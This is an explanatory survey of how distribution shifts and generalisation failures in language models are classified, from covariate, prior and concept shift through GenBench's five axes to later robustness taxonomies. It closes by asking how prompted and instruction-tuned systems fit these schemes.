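# Distribution shifts and generalisation failures in language models: the published taxonomies and how they apply to task-tuned and prompted systems

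## Task-tuned and prompted models, and what a distribution shift is

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. People use these models to sort reviews, answer questions, translate and write code, and developers judge them by their scores on test items with known answers. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives later. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews faces a distribution shift when someone uses it on reviews of kitchen appliances. If the shift lowers its accuracy, researchers call that a generalisation failure.

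Most language models begin with pretraining, which needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the right answers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the word pieces in each passage, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Other models learn to predict each next word from the words before it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 this way. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

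A pretrained model can fill in or continue a text. To make it do a particular task, a developer either changes its parameters or specifies the task in the text it continues.

### An example task: natural language inference

Much of the research on generalisation failures uses one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to judge whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Here is an invented item, laid out as a row of a labelled dataset:

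| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two bakers are carrying trays of bread into the shop. | Some people are carrying food. | entailment |

The label would be contradiction for the hypothesis "Both bakers are asleep" and neutral for "The bread is for a wedding", which could be true or false given the premise.

Two large datasets of such rows come up often. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction and telephone calls. Paid crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both. For MultiNLI, each worker saw a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely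 correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Four more workers then relabelled each development and test pair, and the majority of the five labels became the official answer.

### Task tuning

Task tuning, which most papers call fine-tuning, updates a pretrained model's parameters on labelled examples of one task. In the recipe of Devlin and colleagues, the bakers' row passes through the following steps. The program joins the two sentences into one sequence and puts a special marker in front. The network turns that marker into a vector *C*, a list of 1,024 numbers in the larger BERT model. A new output layer *W*, with one row of weights per label, converts *C* into three scores, and a function called softmax converts the scores into three probabilities that add up to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label:

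loss = −log p(entailment | premise, hypothesis)

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of rows.

Tuning adjusts all of the model's roughly 340 million parameters, though the new output layer holds only 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights. After three passes over MultiNLI's 392,702 training rows, BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on the test set. The tuned model only outputs one of three labels for a pair of sentences, so a different task requires tuning another copy.

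### Prompting

Prompting leaves the parameters alone and puts the task into the input. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, give a pattern for NLI that turns the bakers' item into this:

> Two bakers are carrying trays of bread into the shop. Question: Some people are carrying food. Yes or No?

The program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and to "No" as the next word, and takes the higher as the answer. A fixed table, known as a verbalizer, links the words to the labels: "Yes" means entailment, "No" means that there is none. A prompt like this one, with an instruction or question and no solved examples, is zero-shot. The developer can also put solved examples, or demonstrations, in front of the test item:

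> A girl is reading on a train. Question: The girl is swimming. Yes or No? No
>
> Two bakers are carrying trays of bread into the shop. Question: Some people are carrying food. Yes or No?

This is in-context learning. Brown and colleagues typically fitted between 10 and 100 demonstrations into GPT-3's input, and these often helped. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. They also use "in-context learning" for zero-shot prompts, whereas Mosbach and colleagues reserve it for prompts with demonstrations. The narrower sense is more useful for studying shifts, because demonstrations are data and can differ from the test item in ways that a bare instruction cannot.

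In-context learning is "learning" only in a loose sense, because the prompt does not change the model's weights. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from pretraining.

### Methods between the two

Some methods combine a prompt with parameter updates. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) set out a scheme in which a pattern and a verbalizer let a model classify by filling a blank with a word such as "Yes" or "No". Developers can tune a model in this format by computing the loss on the label words, without adding an output layer. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) tuned the same 355-million-parameter model with prompts and, separately, with a new output layer, then measured how many extra labelled rows the second version needed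 to match the first. On MultiNLI it needed about 3,500. On one task, which tests word senses, the prompt made performance worse.

They also swapped the label words for random first names. On MultiNLI this hardly hurt the prompted version's performance, because with enough labelled examples the model learned what the names stood for. The words' original meanings matter far less when training can override them, which is a good reason to class the method with task tuning even though its inputs look like prompts.

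Instruction-tuned models belong with prompted models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings for each, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. To test it on natural language inference (NLI), they trained a version without any NLI datasets or paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are close. Given only an instruction, the resulting model beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Instruction tuning had changed its parameters without training it on the task under test. Accordingly, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, exclude instruction tuning from their definition of task tuning. They use the term "adaptation data" for the examples that fit a model to a task, whether these are rows of a tuning set or demonstrations in a prompt.

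Few current general models separate the training stages as cleanly as Wei and colleagues did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model from start to finish. The developers pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then "midtrained" it on another 100 billion, into which they deliberately mixed instruction data. Supervised tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning followed. Even the "base" version of such a model has therefore been trained on instruction data, so a zero-shot prompt to it is zero-shot only in the sense that the prompt contains no examples.

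Task-tuned models are also still in use. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. The tuned models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Stronger general models have appeared since, but cost remains a good reason to use tuned models for high-volume sorting into fixed categories.

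### Random splits and what they leave out

Developers test a model on items it has not seen to find out whether it has learned a task or only memorised its examples. They usually get these items from a random train-test split, in which they shuffle one collection of labelled items, set part of it aside for testing and train on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the field's standard for decades. Models improved very quickly by this measure. Scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks that includes MultiNLI, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year.

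A random split preserves the peculiarities of the dataset in both parts, because the training and test rows come from the same sources, workers and instructions. Suppose that workers asked to write a false sentence tend to use the word "not". Then "not" predicts contradiction just as well in the test rows as in the training rows. A model that relies on this pattern, usually called a shortcut, scores highly without comparing the two sentences.

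*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared results on random splits with results on new samples from similar sources, such as another newspaper or the next day's tweets. Results were worse on the new samples for all seven tasks tested. One task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. A classifier built on BERT removed about 81% of the errors that random guessing would make on random splits, but only 45% on sentences from a different collection of books. A program that labels parts of speech dropped much less, from 96.2% to 92.7% on the same measure. Without its final layer, the program did worse on random splits (95.2%) but slightly better on the new newspaper text (93.0%), so a developer choosing by random-split score would have picked the version that did worse on new text.

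Most of those systems were small even for 2020, so the sizes of the gaps have dated. The problem itself has outlived them. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tuned two openly released models of about 30 billion parameters on 128 SNLI examples each, with two labels, so that guessing scores 50%. On SNLI's own test data the models are nearly level. On two other datasets they are far apart, and in opposite directions:

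| Test data | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the tuning data) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| SciTail (built from science questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS (sentences that share most of their words) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A reader could not predict the other two rows from the top row. Random splits are still useful, because they measure how well a model has learned one collection. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the debate, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the test.

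### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

"Data that differs" needs a sharper definition, and probability theory supplies one. Write *x* for an input and *y* for its label. A dataset is then a sample from a distribution p(x, y), which Hupkes and colleagues split into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The probability of drawing a certain input together with a certain label equals the probability of drawing that input times the probability of that label given that input. For NLI, *x* is a pair of sentences. The factor p(x) describes how likely different pairs are. For example, bakers with trays are more likely to appear in photo captions than in government reports. The factor p(y|x) is the rule that links pairs to labels, which is the task itself.

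That rule is seldom purely logical. All five labels were the same for only 58.2% of the MultiNLI pairs that workers checked. One pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis that the speaker likes cheese too much to give up dairy. Three of the four checkers chose neutral and one chose entailment. For such a pair, p(y|x) is split between two labels, and the split might differ with a different group of workers.

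Test data is in-distribution when both factors match those of the reference data, as they do in a random split, apart from chance differences. It is out-of-distribution when at least one factor differs, and the published taxonomies name types of shift largely by which factor that is. Both terms are relative to the reference data, so a photo caption is in-distribution for a model tuned on SNLI but out-of-distribution for one tuned on telephone calls.

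A shift also does not always cause a failure. Williams and colleagues kept five of MultiNLI's ten genres out of the training set, and the tuned BERT model still scored 85.9% on those, against 86.7% on the genres it was trained on. But in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) tuned a smaller BERT on SNLI and tested it on SICK, another NLI dataset. Accuracy fell from 90.4% on SNLI to 56.9% on SICK, although both datasets draw on image captions. The two were built by different methods, and SICK seems to define contradiction more narrowly, so p(y|x) may have changed as well as p(x).

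All these comparisons rely on a known reference, the tuning set, which anyone with access can read. A prompted model has at most a few demonstrations as adaptation data and otherwise relies on its earlier training. For most models with public parameters, outsiders do not know exactly what that training contained, as *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) points out. To be sure that its inputs are out-of-distribution, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) designs a toy test in which a model is trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then tested on text with typing errors added.

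Brown and colleagues expected prompting to be safer than tuning. They argued that a large model has the capacity to learn accidental patterns and that tuning on a narrow dataset gives it the opportunity, whereas a zero-shot prompt involves no such dataset. They made an exception for patterns that are very widespread in the pretraining text. They did not test the argument by tuning GPT-3 for comparison. By then, researchers had compiled most of their catalogue of generalisation failures from tuned models. Experiments are needed to establish how many of these failures also occur in prompted models, which ones take a different form, and which failures of prompted models are missing from the catalogue.

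## Published taxonomies of shifts and generalisation failures

The oldest taxonomies of distribution shift come from statistics and general machine learning, and sort shifts by which part of the distribution p(x, y) changes. Researchers who work on text have since added other criteria, such as where the test items came from, which features of the text changed, and whether the model can detect the change. Because the criteria differ, the same test set can belong to different groups in different taxonomies.

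### Covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift

Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, listed six kinds of shift and described how the data are generated in each. The simplest is covariate shift, in which the distribution p(x) of the inputs, or covariates, changes while the rule p(y|x) stays the same. His example is a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for those who still do.

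On this account, covariate shift harms a model only if the model has learned an approximation of the true rule rather than the rule itself. A straight line fitted to a curve may be close to it where most of the training points lie and far from it elsewhere, so the error grows when the test points fall there. Text classifiers usually learn only an approximation, because they are trained on a few kinds of text.

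Prior probability shift is a change in p(y), which is how common each label is. Storkey's example is spam filtering, where he assumes that the label produces the input: someone decides to send spam and then chooses words to suit. The distribution of words within each class, p(x|y), stays fixed, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that the filter needs:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

A change in p(y) therefore usually changes p(y|x) as well. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 50% of spam and 5% of other email. If half of all email is spam, a message containing "prize" has a 91% chance of being spam. If 10% of email is spam, the chance falls to 53%.

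The other four kinds in the list differ more from one another. Sample selection bias arises when an unknown process keeps items out of the data, as when a street survey misses people who have trouble walking. Imbalanced data is a shift that developers introduce on purpose to make computing or modelling easier. Domain shift is a change in how something is measured, and source component shift is a change in how much each of several sources contributes to the data.

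Three years later, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, complained that the field had no standard vocabulary. They found six different terms for the general idea alone, including "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found a definition of covariate shift on which p(y|x) changes, the reverse of the usual one. They proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the training and test distributions, and these names for the main types:

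- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same.
- Prior probability shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same.

Concept shift, which earlier papers mostly called "concept drift", does not appear in the 2009 book. The book does include sample selection bias, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues count it as a cause of shifts rather than a type of shift.

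Moreno-Torres and colleagues also attach a causal condition to these names, which later writers often drop. In credit card fraud, the customer's behaviour (the input) determines whether there is fraud (the label). In medical diagnosis, the disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the input). They use "covariate shift" only for problems like fraud and "prior probability shift" only for problems like diagnosis. For problems like diagnosis, they also define concept shift differently, as a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays the same. They considered cases in which both factors of the distribution change "impossible to solve".

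### Two meanings of "label shift"

The vocabulary is not settled. GenBench, the taxonomy that Hupkes and colleagues built for language research, uses "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), though they note that others call this concept shift. In much of machine learning, "label shift" instead means a change in p(y), also called prior probability shift. The lecture slides in MIT's *Dataset shift* use it in that sense, but their example, that "diabetes" now means something different, sounds more like a change in p(y|x). The University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution shift* notes call a change in p(y|x) "concept shift", which is the safer name.

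Changes in p(y) and p(y|x) need different fixes. If the share of positive reviews on a film site rises from 50% to 80%, p(y) has changed, and a developer who knows the new share can substitute it for the old one in Bayes' rule. If readers start to count lukewarm reviews as negative, p(y|x) has changed, and the developer needs new labels.

GenBench has no separate category for a change in p(y). If many texts are ambiguous, such a change alters both p(x) and p(y|x), as in the spam example. If every text clearly belongs to one class, p(y|x) is always 0 or 1 and does not change, so the result is a covariate shift.

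### The five axes of GenBench

Hupkes and colleagues developed GenBench by reviewing 449 papers. It classifies an experiment on five axes: why the researchers ran it, what kind of generalisation they tested, which distribution changed, how they obtained the data, and which stages of the model's development the change occurred between.

**Motivation.** A practical study examines where people can use a model or how to improve it. A cognitive study compares models with people, or uses models to form hypotheses about people. An intrinsic study tests whether the model has learned the task in the intended way, and a fairness study tests whether it works equally well for different groups and for languages with little data. The same experiment can serve several of these purposes, but the conclusion depends on which one the researcher has in mind. If a model fails on unusual sentences, it may still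 be fine for practical use, but a researcher with an intrinsic motivation concludes that it never learned the task.

**Generalisation type.** There are six:

| Type | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Compositional | Work out the meaning of a new combination of parts that it already knows |
| Structural | Handle grammatical forms that were missing from its training data, without having to interpret them |
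| Cross-task | Adapt to several different tasks |
| Cross-lingual | Do a task in one language after learning it from labelled examples in another |
| Cross-domain | Handle text on a different subject or in a different style |
| Robustness | Do the task without relying on accidental patterns in the training data |

These types can overlap. "Domain" has no precise definition, and Hupkes and colleagues apply it to genres, degrees of formality, dialects and, more loosely, time periods. Robustness differs from the other types because the shift is usually an unintended result of how the data was collected. In one of their examples, a toxicity classifier gives a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man" because "gay" is common in the toxic comments in its training data.

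**Shift type.** This axis includes covariate shift, "label shift" and full shift. In a full shift, p(x) and p(y|x) both change, as when a model is trained on music and then on language. Hupkes and colleagues are less pessimistic about full shifts than Moreno-Torres and colleagues were. They point out that a model can sometimes cope without retraining, because a full shift does not necessarily give the same input two different labels. The other two values are "multiple shifts", for studies with several shifts at once, and "assumed shift", for studies that claim a shift without checking how the test and training data are related.

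One published example of a change in p(y|x) is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A model that sees only the phrase cannot classify both correctly. One remedy is to train the model further on the new domain. Another is to add the product name to the input, as in "mascara: it doesn't run". This turns the concept shift into a covariate shift, because p(y|x) is then the same across domains and only the mix of inputs differs. A prompt that names the task has a similar effect.

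The move from software to mascara in this example is a change of domain. Hupkes and colleagues state in a footnote that they count changes of domain as covariate shifts if the task stays the same, unless a paper specifies otherwise. This convention is hard to test, because comparing p(y|x) in two collections requires the same *x* in both, and beyond short phrases almost no text occurs twice. When a paper reports a covariate shift between two sets of reviews, it usually relies on the judgement that readers would apply the same standard to both.

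**Shift source.** Hupkes and colleagues imagine a pool of all the data in an experiment, the base distribution, in which each item has some property τ (the Greek letter tau). A partition rule *f* returns true or false for each value of τ, and the test set consists of the items for which its rule returns true:

p(x_test, y_test) = p(x_base, y_base | f_test(τ) = true)

The training and pretraining sets have their own rules. For example, if τ is sentence length, sentences of up to 20 words could go in the training set and longer ones in the test set.

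The four sources of shift differ in how much the experimenter controls. With naturally occurring shifts, such as those between two existing corpora from different years, the experimenter controls neither the pool of data nor the rule that divides it. When the experimenter splits one natural corpus, for example by length, they control only the rule. In a generated shift, either the training or the test data is natural and the experimenter constructs the other, most often the test set. In fully generated data, the experimenter controls everything. More control makes it easier to find the cause of a failure but harder to estimate how often that failure will occur in ordinary use. More than a fifth of the practically motivated studies in the review nevertheless used artificial splits or fully generated data.

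**Shift locus.** The last axis records the stages between which the data differ. It has five values:

- Train–test: a model trained in one stage meets different test data.
- Finetune train–test: a pretrained model meets test data that differs from its tuning data.
- Pretrain–train: the tuning data differs from the pretraining data, but the final test uses a random split of the tuning data.
- Pretrain–test: a pretrained model goes straight to the test, as many prompted models do.
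- Multiple loci: the data differ both between pretraining and tuning and between tuning and testing.

The locus of a shift limits what a result can show. If accuracy drops between a tuning set and its test set, the drop is evidence about that tuning set and how the developer used it. A pretrain–train experiment instead measures how useful the pretraining was for a new task.

### Artificial edits, text features and shortcuts

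Other taxonomies are simpler, and some were made for a specific purpose. In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) divide test sets into those made by perturbing existing inputs and those drawn from a naturally different distribution. They measure robustness in both cases as accuracy on the new data.

They then divide perturbations by their effect on the correct answer. Some edits, such as swapping two letters or paraphrasing a sentence, are meant to preserve the correct answer, while others are small but deliberately change it. A good model's answer should change only in the second case. In practice, many edits that researchers intended to preserve the correct answer turn out to change it or to leave human readers disagreeing about it.

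The distinction between artificial and natural shifts matters because robustness to one may not carry over to the other. Wang and colleagues point out that in image recognition, robustness to artificial shifts has brought little or no robustness to natural ones. They found too few comparisons to say whether the same is true for text. They see reliance on spurious correlations as a common explanation for both kinds of failure. These correlations are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but are not part of the task.

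Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the text itself. They assume that any representation φ(x) of an input has two separate parts:

φ(x) = [φ_s(x); φ_b(x)]

Background features φ_b are independent of the label, so p(φ_b|y) = p(φ_b), while semantic features φ_s depend on it. Moving from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads is a background shift, because words like "movie" and "book" change while words of praise like "beautifully" stay much the same. A request for meal vouchers is a semantic shift for an airline booking system when that class of request was not in its training data. When both kinds of feature change, Arora and colleagues classify the shift by the more prominent change.

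The purpose of this division was to explain why methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs disagree. One method flags an input if the classifier is unsure of its answer. Another flags it if a language model finds the text improbable. Arora and colleagues scored both on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Shift | Improbable text | Unsure classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
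| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |

The division therefore predicts which detector will work, at least on ordinary datasets. It does worse on challenge sets, whose items are built or selected so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, because such shortcuts fit neither category. In natural language inference, for example, a cue such as "not" is tied to the label in the training data, unlike a background feature, but it is not part of the task. Arora and colleagues call such cues "spurious semantic features". On most of their challenge sets, the classifier's uncertainty was little better than chance at detecting shifted examples, and they concluded that the field needs a better framework.

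A later survey, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023), gives shortcuts their own branch. It separates differences in the data, which exist whatever the model, from shortcut features, which depend on what a model has learned. For example, a classifier should call "I like this movie" positive because of "like". If it relies on "movie" instead, it has learned a pattern that only happens to hold in its training set. Yang, Song and colleagues criticise Wang and colleagues for conflating data differences with shortcut features.

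The distinction is useful because two models can face the same test set when only one has learned the shortcut. But data and features describe two aspects of the same failure, not separate groups of failures. Yang and colleagues put contrast sets, in which people make small changes to existing items, under data, although such sets are a standard way to expose shortcuts. They also use "open-set label shift" for test items from classes absent in training, which adds a third meaning to that term.

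### Robustness surveys for large language models

By 2025, surveys focused on large general models and used much broader categories. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists seven dimensions of robustness: deliberate attacks, out-of-distribution data, reworded prompts, noisy input, consistent and reliable output, fairness under stress, and the demands of particular tasks such as logical reasoning. The survey keeps covariate and concept shift as subdivisions of the out-of-distribution dimension, which it also divides into unfamiliar knowledge, style and language.

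Kumar and Mishra acknowledge that the dimensions overlap. The overlap is unavoidable because the list mixes several criteria. It defines attacks by intent, noise by the state of the input, consistency by the output, and fairness by who bears the errors. A misspelled word counts as noise if a user typed it by accident and as an attack if someone inserted it deliberately, though the model receives the same text.

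*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses three headings: adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness, and evaluation. Adversarial robustness includes ordinary spelling mistakes and very long prompts, which need not involve an adversary. Out-of-distribution robustness covers detecting unfamiliar inputs, methods that tune only a small share of a model's parameters, and hallucination, in which a model states things that are false or unfounded. Because the tuning methods are a remedy and hallucination is a symptom, the scheme is more useful as a list of research topics than as a classification of shifts.

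Their formal definition of robustness is more informative. Simplified, it adds up three quantities:

loss on the original items + α × loss on the altered items + β × distance between the two results

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. The last part measures consistency, or how much a model's answers agree when a researcher changes something that should not affect them. In the older taxonomies, a failure was a drop in accuracy between two distributions. Researchers can measure consistency without correct labels or knowledge of the training data, which makes it attractive for models whose training data is secret. But it cannot replace accuracy, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

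### Shifts that the model cannot observe

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, split a shift into an observable component, which the model's numerical representation of the text captures, and an unobservable component, which it does not. A variable can be unobservable because it lies outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, or because the model loses it when turning the text into numbers, even though a human reader can easily see it. A shift that is observable to a strong model can therefore be unobservable to a weak one.

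This matters for a common correction. Suppose a developer has labelled reviews from an old source and unlabelled reviews from a new one. The developer can estimate accuracy on the new source by giving each old review a weight:

weight = q(h(x)) / p(h(x))

Here h(x) is the representation of the text, p is its distribution in the old source and q is its distribution in the new one. A kind of review that is twice as common in the new source counts twice as much. The method assumes that reviews with the same representation have the same average loss in both sources. Lin and colleagues assume this only for reviews that also share the full text *x* and any relevant outside variables *z*. If *z* differs between the sources, p(y|h(x)) can change even though the underlying rule has not, and h(x) alone cannot distinguish this from a concept shift. "It doesn't run" is an example, with the type of product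 as the missing *z*.

Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias. Lin and colleagues estimate how bad it could be:

worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + ρ C_Y C_D σ ν

A developer can calculate two of the factors from the data: σ, which grows when the observable features predict the loss poorly, and ν, which grows when the weights are very uneven. The other three describe the hidden variables. C_Y is how much they would add to predictions of the loss, C_D is how much they would add to an explanation of the shift, and ρ is how closely these two effects are related. The developer can't calculate these directly and has to assume values, for instance based on the measured effect of hiding some known features.

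They tested this on GPT-4.1 with MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training, and with two altered versions, one that changes surface details such as the numbers and one that changes the logic of the solution. The usual correction overestimated performance on both, and by more when the logic changed. GPT-4.1's own representations differed greatly between the original problems and those with changed logic. The representations from older models such as BERT barely differed, so most of that shift was unobservable with those models.

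In other experiments they trained models to minimise the worst-case loss. This improved results on the new data up to a point, after which more pessimistic assumptions made them worse. On hate speech from two social media sites, the best assumed strength of the hidden variables (the product ρ C_Y C_D) was about 0.06. It was about 0.8 on sentences split by the emotion that the writer intended, where the labels record what readers perceived. The higher value makes sense because the writer's intention is not directly visible in the text. The approach is most useful when the new source has no labels, but the developer must then guess the strength of the hidden variables. With labels, the developer can infer the strength, but can also measure accuracy directly.

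### One classifier, four test sets

Suppose that a developer tunes a model on film reviews that readers have marked as positive or negative, and then tries it on four new test sets:

- **Restaurants:** reviews of restaurants, marked by similar readers.
- **Typing errors:** film reviews with random typing errors added.
- **Flipped reviews:** film reviews in which people have changed as few words as possible to reverse the sentiment.
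- **Stricter readers:** film reviews from the original source, marked by new readers who count lukewarm reviews as negative.

The table applies each taxonomy to them. Some entries are judgement calls, since few of the definitions were written with these cases in mind.

| Taxonomy | Restaurants | Typing errors | Flipped reviews | Stricter readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storkey | covariate | domain (measurement) | covariate | not listed |
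| Moreno-Torres and colleagues | covariate | covariate | covariate | concept |
| GenBench, generalisation type | cross-domain | robustness | robustness | robustness |
| GenBench, shift type | covariate | covariate | covariate | "label" |
| GenBench, shift source | natural | generated | generated | natural |
| Wang and colleagues | natural | artificial, label-preserving | artificial, label-changing | natural |
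| Arora and colleagues | background | background | semantic | no category |
| Yang and colleagues | data | data | data and features | data |
| Zhang and colleagues | out-of-distribution | adversarial | out-of-distribution | out-of-distribution |
| Kumar and Mishra | out-of-distribution, covariate | noisy input | out-of-distribution, covariate | out-of-distribution, concept |
| Lin and colleagues | mostly observable | depends on the model | depends on the model | unobservable |

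GenBench's other two axes do not distinguish between the four, because the locus is finetune train–test for all of them and the motivation depends on the developer.

The disagreement is clearest for typing errors and flipped reviews. Wang and colleagues class both as artificial edits, while Arora and colleagues group typing errors with restaurants and put flipped reviews in the opposite group. Zhang and colleagues count typing errors as adversarial, but their formula for adversarial robustness requires the correct answer to stay the same, which rules out flipped reviews. In flipped reviews, the text and the label both change but the rule linking them stays the same, so they are not a concept shift, though the changed labels can easily make them look like one.

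Shifts in the same category can have very different effects on accuracy. Arora and colleagues tuned a classifier on the short film reviews of SST-2, and it scored 93.8% on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp's business reviews. When they tuned on IMDB's film reviews instead, accuracy was 95.5% on IMDB, 95.4% on Yelp and 89.2% on SST-2. All three shifts are background shifts in their scheme and covariate shifts by GenBench's convention, yet the only large drop was between two sets of film reviews. Text length is a plausible reason. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness (2023)*, which also reports better results on Yelp than on the film reviews used for training, suggests that Yelp's longer texts contain more clues to the sentiment.

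The stricter readers are a different kind of problem, because the reviews themselves have not changed. A detector that examines only the text cannot detect this shift, and Arora and colleagues' scheme, which describes changes in the features of the text, has no category for it. The developer could discover it only from new labels or a note on who assigned them, not from more unlabelled reviews.

Even the entry for restaurants depends on where the labels came from. If the labels are the writers' own star ratings rather than readers' judgements, the opinion came before the text and shaped it, as a disease causes its symptoms. Under Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definitions, covariate shift cannot occur in this case, and a change from film reviews to restaurant reviews with the same share of positive ratings is concept shift.

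## Where a prompted system fits in these taxonomies

To place a prompted system in these taxonomies, a researcher first has to choose the reference data. The pretraining text, the instruction-tuning examples, the preference data from later training, and the demonstrations in the prompt could each take the place of a tuning set. Whether a test item counts as unusual can depend on which of these the researcher chooses.

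### Choosing a reference distribution

One solution is to define the term separately for each stage of training, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. If p_k is the distribution of the data in stage *k*, an input *x* is out-of-distribution for that stage when

p_k(x) < t_k

where t_k is a threshold that the researcher has to choose. An input is out-of-distribution for the model as a whole if this holds for any stage that matters to the task. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may resemble the pretraining text but not the instruction-tuning examples. If the model fails on it, the model probably has the knowledge and did not follow the instruction, so more facts in the prompt would not help.

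This definition covers only changes in the inputs, so it excludes the change to stricter readers of film reviews. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, uses a wider definition for language models that also includes changes in the task rule, the prompt style, the tools available to the model and the safety policy.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also sort reference distributions by how much of them a researcher can see. A distribution is fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. Pretraining data is often partially observable or unobservable. Researchers can therefore choose as their reference either the demonstrations, which they can read, or the pretraining data, which shaped the model far more but which they mostly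 can't read.

### An empty training set, or demonstrations as adaptation data

GenBench's formalism takes the pretraining data as the reference. Hupkes and colleagues describe training as a step that turns the pretrained parameters θ̂ into final parameters θ*:

p(θ* | X_tr, Y_tr, φ_tr, θ̂)

Here X_tr and Y_tr are the training inputs and labels, and φ_tr stands for settings such as the learning rate. According to a footnote, X_tr and Y_tr are both empty for in-context learning. Demonstrations do not change the parameters, so θ* equals θ̂. The whole prompt, including the demonstrations, is then part of the test input, and the only remaining shift is between pretraining and test data.

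On this view, an experiment measures how well a finished model, or the procedure that pretrained it, performs on certain prompts. Suppose accuracy on photo captions drops when a developer replaces demonstrations about photos with ones from telephone calls. In GenBench's formalism, this is a change in the test inputs, and there is no separate way to record that the model picked up something unhelpful from the demonstrations.

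In *Mind the instructions*, Weber and colleagues, who include the first author of GenBench, treat demonstrations as the equivalent of a tuning set and call the difference between demonstrations and test data a covariate shift. On their GenBench card they mark the locus as finetune train–test, although half of the comparison consists of prompted models with no tuning on the task.

This choice lets researchers run the same experiment on both kinds of system. They adapt each model once with an ordinary dataset and once with a challenge set, keep the test items fixed, and compare the scores. Since only the adaptation data has changed, a difference in score shows how much the model depends on that data. A small difference does not rule out shortcuts, because the model may have learned one in pretraining and would then use it with either set of demonstrations.

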